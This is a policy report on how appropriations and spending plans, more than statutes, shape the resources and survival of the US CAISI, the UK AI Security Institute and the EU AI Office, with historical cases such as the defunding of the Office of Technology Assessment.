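# How public budgets constrain government AI safety bodies, whatever their legal basis

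## Three government AI safety bodies and how each is paid for

Government AI safety bodies are public offices that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or supervise the companies that build them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each set one up between late 2023 and early 2024. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the European one is the European AI Office (EU AI Office). None of them funds itself. Congress and the White House decide how much CAISI may spend, and the Treasury and Parliament do the same for the UK AISI. The EU AI Office depends on the budget that the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopt every year.

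### The three bodies

President Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025) and became industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with that order. The centre's page on the NIST website is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though Congress approved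 its current funding under the name CAISI. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and run unclassified evaluations of models, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also assess foreign systems, including GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. No statute created the centre, which operates under the Commerce Secretary's authority over NIST.

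Rishi Sunak's government launched Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce ministers had formed earlier that year. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test models from the leading developers, in some cases before release, and study how to make AI systems safer. They have worked with their American counterparts throughout, and NIST lists joint tests from before and after the two bodies changed their names. The UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and because ministers created it without an act of Parliament, it has no power to make a company hand over a model.

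The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and put it inside the directorate-general that handles digital policy. The office's best-known task is to supervise general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents. It has the strongest legal basis of the three bodies. The AI Act, a binding EU regulation of 2024, names the office and lets the Commission demand information from model developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Until these enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, Commission officials could ask a developer for access to a model but could not require it.

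### How each budget works

In US law, an authorisation creates or continues a body or programme and may state how much Congress could spend on it, while an appropriation lets an agency commit public money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the House Science Committee had voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill would give CAISI a statutory basis, but the extra money would still need an appropriation.

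Appropriations normally cover one fiscal year (FY), which starts on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The president first submits a budget request, which has no force until Congress acts. Committees in both chambers then draft twelve appropriations bills. The bill for the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the science agencies includes NIST's money.

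The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for FY2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), shows how such a law works. Its opening clause grants sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated" for the year ending 30 September 2027. The first item is $590 million for the International Trade Administration, a sister agency of NIST. Of that, $102 million would stay available for a further year, $12 million would have to come from fees, and at least $16.4 million would have to be spent on enforcing anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties against China. A single line in an appropriations act can therefore set an amount, a time limit, a source of income and a purpose. For divisions too small to have their own line, Congress normally sets out its wishes in an explanatory statement, which accompanies the act and describes how an agency should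 divide a larger sum.

Congress rarely finishes its twelve annual spending bills on time. When it doesn't, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. Smith (2026) reported on 1 September, in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, that Congress had approved one for FY2027, running to 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had completed the bills by 30 November. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Without one, agencies would face their third lapse in funding of the year. A budget line the size of CAISI's, at a rate of $10 million a year, gets about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, and managers have to plan without knowing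 what the full year will bring.

The British system starts with a plan for several years. In a Spending Review, the Treasury sets spending limits for each department, and the department divides its share among the bodies it funds. DSIT (2025) published such a division in October 2025, covering its research and development money up to 2029/30. Each year, the government also presents Estimates, which are spending requests for the financial year that starts on 1 April, and MPs approve them in an act. MPs vote on totals for the whole department, so they don't vote separately on the UK AISI's funding. A later government can reopen a Spending Review.

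The EU's annual budgets must fit within seven-year spending ceilings, currently set by the multiannual financial framework for 2021 to 2027. The Commission proposes a draft budget for each calendar year, and the Parliament and the Council amend and adopt it. If they have not agreed by January, the institutions may spend roughly a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, which has much the same effect as an American continuing resolution. The budget also includes an establishment plan, which lists the permanent and temporary posts that each institution may fill, so a unit that wants more officials needs a share of those posts as well as money for salaries.

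### The latest figures

| Body | Latest figure | Period | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | FY2026 | A share of NIST's appropriation | Roll Call |
| UK AISI | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then 2026/27 to 2029/30 | A planned programme budget within DSIT's research spending | DSIT |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Mid-2026 | People | Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* |

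The second column can't be used to rank the three bodies, because the sums for CAISI and the British institute cover different things. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) compares the two, putting CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That ratio is correct when the British £60 million is converted at about $1.33 to the pound.

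CAISI receives about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. According to a letter to House appropriators from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), NIST's FY2026 funding was $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The other $45 million pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST, and CAISI's staff work with those colleagues on guidelines and standards. CAISI's real resources are therefore probably larger than $10 million, but the appropriation alone does not show by how much.

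The British figure is closer to a budget for a whole organisation, but it is a forecast. DSIT says its numbers are a guide, because it intends to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and favour those that deliver most. According to a footnote, the institute's £240 million over four years reflects a plan to maintain current operations. That sum is the smallest line in the department's table, and less than half of one per cent of the £55.4 billion allocated.

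The European row gives staff numbers instead of a sum of money. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, provided them in reply to a member of the European Parliament who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The total of 140 overstates the office's size in a comparison with bodies that mainly test models, since most of those people work outside the safety unit. A headcount also leaves out whatever the Commission spends on outside contractors. Converting it to euros would require an average staff cost and a separate tally of contracts, and the result would still not be a budget that anyone had voted on.

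### What control of the money allows

The security of a body's funding has little to do with the strength of its legal basis. The UK AISI has no statute, but it has the longest published spending plan of the three. The EU AI Office is backed by a regulation that only new legislation could undo, yet the number of its posts depends on a budget that the EU sets every year. This leaves the question of what those who control a body's budget can do to it without changing its legal basis.

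Funding appears to give governments a good deal of control over AI safety bodies. Whether it is decisive, as some people would claim, needs testing, because governments have other ways to steer an office. The Trump administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired the appointee within days, ABC News reported, and officials at the centre were later asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's allocation was $10 million throughout.

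Budgetary pressure takes four forms: a cut, a freeze, a delay, and money with conditions. A cut is the plainest, because anyone can see that the new budget is smaller than the last, and in most systems somebody has to vote for it. In the United States, the president's budget request can propose a cut, but Congress can ignore it. The UK AISI's budget fell from £66 million to £60 million, a 9 per cent cut that few people outside the department are likely to have noticed.

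Under a freeze, the budget stays the same while pay, computing costs or duties grow. A government can let this happen without announcing it. Four years at £60 million is a freeze. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, the £60 million of 2029/30 will be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. The number of posts can also be frozen. The EU AI Office took on its full enforcement powers in August 2026, and if its staff does not grow to match, each official will have more to supervise.

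Delay is different because the money already exists on paper. Congress may be late with a full-year appropriation, or it may act on time and the executive may then withhold the money, which US budget lawyers call impoundment. An agency generally cannot make new commitments from a one-year appropriation after 30 September, so withholding the money until October is in effect a cut that no legislator voted for. Delay is especially awkward for an office that mostly hires specialists, since a manager can hardly offer someone a job when the funds may not arrive.

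The remaining form attaches conditions to the money without changing the total. Some conditions protect spending on a purpose and others limit it, and the difference can be two or three words. The Senate draft's "not less than" $16.4 million for trade enforcement against China is a floor, and an agency that spent less would be breaking the law. "Up to" $10 million for CAISI is a ceiling, so NIST's managers could give the centre $6 million in a year and still comply with the wording. ARI and ABC News both omit "up to", which makes the centre's $10 million sound more certain than it is. Conditions can also apply to hiring. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI could hire, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to lift the cap and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call.

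## Why a law that creates a body does not pay for it

Congress can close a federal body without repealing the law that created it. Under the US Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", so a statute that sets up an office and lists its duties does not give it any money to spend. If Congress leaves the office out of its appropriations acts, the staff have to stop work, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials from committing money that Congress has not provided.

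The Congressional Budget Office (2024) estimates what bills would cost, and it separates spending that follows from a law without any further vote (direct spending) from spending that requires a later appropriation. H.R. 9194, for example, would have authorised $5 million a year for NIST to work on the risks of engineering biology. The office estimated that the bill would have no effect on direct spending. It expected the work to cost $23 million over five years, but only if appropriators supplied the money.

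Some bodies start with a legal mandate but no budget of their own. Congress's latest annual defence policy act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the committee as a way for senior defence officials to track progress towards artificial general intelligence in the United States and among its adversaries. The Institute for Law & AI is more cautious, noting that the act provides no dedicated staff or budget and that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027.

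### Two offices that Congress closed in 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the best-known American body that lost its funding but kept its statute. Congress created it in 1972 to give members their own source of technical advice. In that year's debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* shows that the office's budget grew from $2 million in FY1974 to $21.3 million in FY1995. OTA produced about 750 assessments and other papers over that period.

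From FY1985, Congress's annual appropriations acts limited the office to 143 employees, although the 1972 statute let the director hire whatever staff the work required. The appropriators were therefore setting the office's size as well as its budget. Federal budget documents give a higher figure, 210, for FY1993, probably because the count had started to include contractors.

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and wanted a smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was still open, quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Critics had complained since the 1970s that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress ended its regular funding in 1995 and gave it $3.6 million for FY1996 to wind up its affairs.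 OTA closed on 29 September 1995, two days before the new fiscal year began, according to its own *The OTA Legacy*.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the Congressional Research Service still describes the office's powers in the present tense. Executive departments must hand over information that the office requests, and its governing board of six senators and six representatives may issue subpoenas by majority vote. But the board has had no members since the Congress of 1995–96, and the office has no staff to request information.

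Reviving the office would therefore take money and appointments rather than a new law, and several members of Congress have tried. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, less than a fifth of its last full budget after adjusting for inflation, but the final appropriations act left the money out. By then the Government Accountability Office, another congressional agency, had taken over part of the work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and planned to expand its science and technology team from 49 analysts to 140. The critics of 1995 were partly right that other bodies could do the office's work, but the replacement took years to build.

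In the same year, Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on fair and efficient procedure, but left its founding act of 1964 in place. The agency cost less than $2 million a year. In 2004 Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, two Supreme Court justices who often disagreed, testified in its favour, and Congress passed a law authorising about $3 million a year. Congress renewed the authorisation in 2008 but provided no money until its FY2009 appropriations. The Senate confirmed a chairman in March 2010, more than fourteen years after the conference had closed.

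Cutting both offices saved almost nothing in a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion. Their low cost did not protect them, and may even have made them easier targets, since few voters would notice the loss. CAISI's budget, at up to $10 million a year, is smaller than OTA's was, even before adjusting for inflation.

### Authorised sums and real ones

Closure is the extreme case. More often, Congress keeps a programme going with less money than it authorised, as it recently did with NIST. One part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated about $52.7 billion, mostly for the semiconductor industry, and the Commerce Department could begin planning grants at once. Another part authorised five years of funding growth for NIST and other science agencies, but the money had to come from later appropriations acts.

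For FY2023 the law authorised $1.55 billion for NIST. Congress appropriated more, $1.63 billion, but roughly $330 million of that was construction earmarks, money that legislators direct to named projects, in this case mostly buildings at universities and other outside institutions. NIST's own programmes received less than the law authorised. Its laboratories received $953 million, including some earmarks, against an authorised $979 million. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers, received $175 million against $275 million.

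The gap widened in FY2024, when the authorised sums rose as the law had scheduled but NIST's total appropriation fell to $1.46 billion. Congress appropriated $1.08 billion for the laboratories, but about $220 million of that went to earmarks. The remaining $860 million or so was about $120 million less than the law had authorised for FY2023. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, that fiscal year.

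Conversely, Congress pays for some programmes after their authorisation has run out. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorisations that had lapsed before the 2026 fiscal year. Congress had still appropriated $494 billion for programmes covered by 512 of them. The office identified no money for the other 935, though it warned that some might be funded from elsewhere.

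Congress now routinely funds programmes whose authorisations have lapsed. The same office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* counted 1,108 lapsed authorisations and $510 billion in associated appropriations. In the three years since, the number has grown by nearly a third, while the sum has barely changed. The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure* treats such spending as neglect, because Congress renews the money without reviewing the programme. House and Senate rules can block an appropriation that lacks a current authorisation, but both chambers often waive them.

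The Congressional Budget Office distinguishes a law that creates an agency from a provision that recommends how much to spend on it, and its count covers only recommendations with an expiry date. The law that created an agency usually has no end date, so the agency can outlive the recommendation. The figures above therefore do not mean that 512 agencies lack a legal basis.

CAISI has never had a statute, but it received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A 2024 bill to give it one would have authorised $10 million for an AI centre at NIST, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). That Congress ended without enacting the bill, and the institute's funding stayed the same in FY2025.

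### The bill to write CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. His four co-sponsors included Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee. A week later, the committee took up a revised text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

Under that text, the Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST and three months to appoint its director. The centre would have no regulatory power, but its director would sign voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests, evaluate American and foreign systems, and compare American progress with that of US adversaries.

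H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, or $120 million in total by FY2032, but Congress could pass it unanimously and then appropriate $10 million, or nothing. Under a rival bill, H.R. 8516, NIST's director would establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations". H.R. 9363 has no such condition, so if it passed and Congress provided no money, the Secretary would still have to set up a centre, presumably with staff and funds from elsewhere in NIST.

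The bill's provisions on the centre would also expire five years after enactment. If the president signed it in December 2026, they would lapse in December 2031, nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. CAISI would then depend, as it does now, on NIST's general powers and on Congress's willingness to keep funding it.

#### How the figure came to be $20 million

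Obernolte himself called the figure "insufficient" at the committee's meeting on 25 June and offered an amendment to authorise $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Babin also favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop, so disagreement between the parties does not explain why he withdrew it.

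Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another explanation, citing two people familiar with the discussions. They said a procedural rule stops bills from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Transformer reported that the rule had stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which is hard to reconcile with Roll Call's report that Obernolte offered an amendment and withdrew it. Both may describe the same abandoned attempt, since members often offer an amendment only to make a point.

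The article does not identify the rule. It may be connected with the House Majority Leader's *Floor Protocols*, the majority party's conditions for bringing a bill to a vote. A 2024 version required sponsors to offset certain new authorisations with reductions elsewhere. It exempted work that an agency could reasonably fund from its regular budget, provided the bill named no sum. Whatever its source, such a limit is odd because it restricts a number that does not commit the government to spend anything.

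A statute that names $20 million could still matter later, because appropriators who wanted to spend less than $100 million could cite it. House rules also let members object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorised amount, just as they can object to one with no authorisation. CAISI currently has no authorised amount. A formal objection is unlikely, because CAISI's money is part of a larger NIST line and Congress often waives the rule.

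#### The limit on expert hires

The bill would let the Secretary hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service process and pay them up to a ceiling tied to the vice-president's salary. This matters for an office that competes with AI companies for staff. But the Secretary could appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", a limit that Obernolte's other withdrawn amendment would have lifted.

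A strict reader could take 15 as the limit for the whole staff, because the same subsection contains the Secretary's general power to appoint the centre's officers and employees. The committee almost certainly didn't mean that. The subsection is headed "critical technical experts", and the limit resembles one in NIST's existing law, which allows the agency 15 special appointments of this type. An administration that wanted a small centre could still adopt the strict reading, but a few extra words in the text would rule it out.

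#### The larger draft and the bill's prospects

Obernolte has a more ambitious plan. With Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, he published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in early June. The two texts differ on almost every point that affects the centre's resources:

| | H.R. 9363, committee text | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised sum | $20 million a year, FY2027–2032 | $100 million a year, FY2027–2029 |
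| Special expert hires | No more than 15 | No limit |
| Income from fees | None | From large developers and licensed auditors |
| Provisions on the centre end | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

The draft would authorise $300 million over three years. Any money Congress appropriated would remain available until the centre spent it, which would remove the annual September deadline. The fees are the only income in either text that would reach the centre without a further vote by appropriators. The rest of the draft's $300 million depends on such a vote, as does the $20 million.

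The draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer concluded that this provision left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats found the override too broad. Some Republicans object too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, calling federal pre-emption a "non-starter". H.R. 9363 leaves state laws alone, which helps explain why the committee backed it unanimously.

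The vote was 29–0, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation. No later step was on record in August. The House and Senate must pass the bill and the president must sign it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Obernolte said in June that he expected to have a better idea of the right sum by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

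### How far a statute protects a body

Transformer argues that a statute would still help protect CAISI from political influence, make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate, and offer stability that might attract talented staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told the publication that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better".

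The strongest argument for a statute is that it would make CAISI harder for the executive to close. A Commerce Secretary created CAISI's predecessor without Congress, and another could close CAISI the same way. The body survived the change of president in 2025, but with a new name and mission statement, as MeriTalk notes. If a statute set its name and duties, only another law could change them.

Congress could also give a statutory centre new work directly. According to Lawfare, Congress wrote the National Security Agency's AI Security Center into law in one defence act and assigned it a specific task in the next. H.R. 9363 would bring a smaller benefit by requiring the Secretary to report the centre's budget to two congressional committees every year, so legislators could see whether NIST was holding back part of the money.

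But a list of duties leaves the Secretary much discretion. Under the bill, the Secretary chooses the director, who would have no fixed term, so the administration could again dismiss a new head after four days. Transformer also reported that officials stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. The bill says that the director "may" publish them, but a director who can be dismissed at any time is unlikely to do so against the Secretary's wishes.

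The benefit for recruitment is harder to judge. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that the government struggles to hire people who could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reported that he proposed bringing in talented people for "tours of duty", which he said "does require resources". Someone who plans to stay for two years may care more about pay and computing power than about whether the office has a permanent charter. Longer-serving managers probably care more about the charter, but H.R. 9363 would give them only five years.

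#### Evidence on how long agencies last

Political scientists have long disputed how hard it is to get rid of federal agencies. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. His method missed any agency that began and ended between those dates. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended, and that an agency was more likely to end when its political opponents took power.

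In later work, Lewis found that agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from the president through features such as a location outside the cabinet departments, a governing board or fixed terms for their leaders. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI none of these. It would keep CAISI inside a bureau of a cabinet department, under a director whom the Secretary can replace, so the bill's supporters can take little reassurance from Lewis's finding.

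It is also hard to tell whether a statute makes a body last longer, because Congress tends to write laws for bodies that it already supports, and those would probably last longer than average without one. Their funding still depends on later Congresses, which may be less supportive. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, all of which began with the backing of some Congress. Programmes were more likely to die or shrink as the party make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created them.

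The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents and is about the same size as CAISI, is the best argument for a statute. President Trump proposed eliminating it in his budget requests for FY2018, FY2019 and FY2020, but Congress gave it $11 million for the first year and $12 million for each of the other two. He proposed eliminating it again in his FY2026 request, and Congress again funded it.

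Because the board was created by statute, he needed Congress to agree to close it, and he could not persuade it to. The board's early history shows the limits of that protection. Congress created it in 1990, but it did not open until 1998 because it had neither money nor members for most of the 1990s. The later proposals to close it also did damage, even though they failed. The inspector general who oversees the board warned that the repeated threat of closure made it harder to hire and keep staff. By May 2020, only one of its five seats was filled, and it had a long backlog of investigations.

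Congress protected the Chemical Safety Board from a president who wanted to eliminate it. OTA also had a statute, but its opponents were the members of Congress who controlled its budget. If H.R. 9363 became law, CAISI would be safer from a Commerce Secretary who wanted to close it, but it would have no more protection than OTA had from an appropriations committee that lost interest.

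## How the US institute's $10 million a year is set

Congress funds NIST through three accounts, which cover its laboratories, manufacturing programmes outside the agency, and buildings. CAISI's $10 million comes from the laboratory account, which stood at $1.25 billion in FY2026. The appropriations act doesn't mention the centre, so the $10 million appears only in the explanatory statement. Presidents of both parties have asked for much more, but Congress has not yet provided it.

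| Fiscal year | Amount for the institute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement, March 2024 |
| 2025 | $10 million | Full-year continuing resolution, March 2025 |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for AI at NIST | Explanatory statement, January 2026 |
| 2027 (request) | $27 million | President's budget request, April 2026 |
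| 2027 (so far) | The FY2026 rate | Continuing resolution to 11 December 2026 |

### From NIST's proposal to the president's request

NIST starts work on a budget line more than a year before the money arrives. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the agency working on three budgets at once. Gates, who runs NIST's budget office, and Szakal, who runs its policy and planning, presented the slides in mid-June 2026. Congress was then debating the FY2027 budget, the administration had already begun on FY2028, and the slides listed NIST's plan for spending its FY2026 money as "under Executive Branch review".

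NIST sends its proposal to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the Secretary's priorities and passes it to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB then adjusts it again. During this process, OMB and the White House science office send agencies a memo on the administration's research priorities. OMB's rules require agencies to keep their proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether NIST's managers wanted more or less for CAISI than the White House eventually sought.

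The first public figure comes from the president's budget request, which is due by law in early February but came in April for FY2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested another $16.053 million for CAISI on top of "the existing base of $11 million", for a total of $27 million. About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid testing of AI systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The request would also add 34 posts to the 93 in NIST's AI programme. CAISI was the only part of NIST for which the administration proposed a programme increase, and the request would cut the agency's total by more than half.

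All of the proposed growth in NIST's AI programme would go to CAISI. The programme's budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, and CAISI's share of it from about a fifth to more than a third.

The $11 million base exceeds the $10 million maximum that Congress had allowed the centre. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper by House Science Committee staff for a July hearing, splits the $17 million increase for AI into $16.053 million for CAISI and $0.947 million of adjustments to the existing budget, which NIST makes mainly to cover inflation. Adding the $0.947 million to $10 million gives roughly $11 million, and adding the $16.053 million brings the total to $27 million. NIST therefore probably credited the whole programme's adjustment to the centre.

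Slides by Gates and Szakal show CAISI's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million. Gates and Szakal seem to have added the full $17 million to a base that already included the adjustment, which would count the adjustment twice. The formal submission to Congress gives a lower figure, which is the one to use.

### What Congress did with earlier requests

The White House's budget request for FY2024 did not include the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The request went to Congress in March 2023, eight months before the White House announced the institute. Congress still had time to add the institute because its appropriations were late. The act became law in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year, and the explanatory statement allowed the institute up to $10 million.

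In the same month, President Biden asked for about $48 million more for NIST's AI work in FY2025, mainly to build up the institute. Congress never answered the request directly. It passed stopgaps through the winter and then, in March 2025, a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year. Full-year continuing resolutions are unusual. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the armed forces had never before spent a whole year under one.

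The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that some accounts in the same group as NIST's shrank under the resolution because Congress removed the previous year's earmarks. NIST's laboratory account fell from $1.08 billion to $857 million for this reason, while the laboratories' own funding hardly changed. The institute stayed at $10 million because the resolution carried over the previous year's level. The requested increase lapsed without anyone in Congress voting against it.

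It isn't clear how much the extra money would have achieved that year. NIST had $51 million for AI in FY2025 and committed only $38.2 million of it. The programme had 81 posts but staff time equivalent to only 67 full-time employees. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so CAISI's share of the shortfall is unknown. They do suggest that the agency had more trouble using its AI money that year than getting it.

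NIST kept its unspent money because Congress normally makes its laboratory funding available until it is spent. The agency expected to commit $70 million to AI in FY2026, more than its new appropriation of $56 million, by drawing on carried-over money.

CAISI did not know its FY2026 budget until more than a quarter of the fiscal year had passed. Congress let funding lapse for 43 days in the autumn of 2025 and then passed a stopgap to 30 January, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, a lobby group for the social sciences. The two chambers reached a final agreement on 5 January 2026, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget newsletter writer fedbudgetguy. The House passed it three days later by 397 votes to 28.

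### A ceiling inside a floor

In the FY2026 statement, appropriators told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI and "up to $10,000,000" of that on CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

The combination protects NIST's other AI researchers better than it protects CAISI. NIST must spend at least $45 million on their work, but it could give CAISI nothing and still follow the instruction.

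Congress can write stronger protection for funding into a bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House committee's appropriations bill for FY2027, has several kinds. For the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, the bill itself sets aside $175 million, so spending that money on anything else would be illegal. For earmarked research projects, it sets aside $274,567,600 and refers to a table in the committee's report for the individual amounts. Such a table is normally only guidance, but the reference makes it part of the law. The bill also forbids NIST to transfer the money to another purpose.

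The bill's paragraph on the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and oceans agency, uses another method. It requires NOAA's managers to follow a procedure in section 505 if they want to depart from the amounts in the committee's report. The paragraph on NIST's laboratories has no such requirement. It provides $1 billion, lists the outside projects, and lets NIST divide the remaining $725 million, which includes CAISI's money.

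### How far an explanatory statement binds

Congress gives explanatory statements a modest formal status. According to the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Regarding H.R. 4366, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), section 4 of that act gave the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". In a conference committee, members settle differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill. Congress now often skips the conference and negotiates informally, and the clause gives the resulting document the same status as one from a conference.

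The clause adds less than it appears to, because a conference committee's statement is not law either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on the legality of federal spending, settled this in a 1975 decision about a Navy fighter aircraft. House and Senate negotiators had written in a conference report that the Navy should adapt the fighter the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked a different design, and LTV Aerospace, which had lost the contract, protested that this defied Congress. GAO ruled that the Navy had broken no law, because the instruction was in the report but not in the act. GAO has since applied the same rule to committee reports and to the breakdowns in agencies' own budget requests, which bind an agency legally only if the act includes or refers to them.

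The Supreme Court adopted GAO's reasoning in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had run a programme in the American Southwest for Native American children with disabilities. Congress had never passed a law requiring it or given it a separate appropriation. The service paid for it from its general budget, and appropriations committees mentioned it with approval in their reports. In 1985 the service closed the programme and moved its staff to a national programme. Families sued, and two lower courts sided with them.

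The justices unanimously reversed those rulings. The Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum, the agency may decide how to divide it among permissible purposes, and courts can't review that choice under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies. Committee reports showed what legislators expected but created no legal duty. Justice David Souter, who wrote the opinion, added that an agency that ignored those expectations might face "grave political consequences".

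CAISI's position is very close to that of the children's programme. No statute requires it, its money comes from a lump sum, and legislators have endorsed it in an accompanying document. If NIST's director closed the centre and spent its share on other laboratory work, an AI developer or researcher who sued would very probably lose. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, has been the director since May 2026. The president nominates the director and can dismiss a director who resists.

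The ruling also strengthens the case for H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law. Souter wrote that an agency must still meet its statutory duties when it decides how to spend a lump sum. If the Secretary of Commerce had a legal duty to establish the centre, closing it would violate the statute and *Lincoln* would no longer be a complete defence, though NIST could still keep the centre very small.

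The same rule applies to the ceiling. "Up to $10,000,000" is also only an expectation, so NIST could legally give CAISI $15 million from its laboratory account. The White House therefore doesn't strictly need Congress to approve $27 million before the centre can grow. It could tell NIST to take the money from other laboratories, though that could start a dispute with the committees that decide the agency's next budget.

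#### What makes agencies comply

Agencies usually follow explanatory statements anyway, because they need money from the appropriators again the following year. Congress also backs the statements with a notice requirement. In recent years, section 505 of the annual act has required agencies to tell both appropriations committees 15 days before they add more than $500,000 or 10 per cent, whichever is less, to an existing programme. Agencies must give the same notice before cutting a programme by 10 per cent, or reorganising or renaming an office. NIST sent the committees such a notice about a reorganisation in April 2026.

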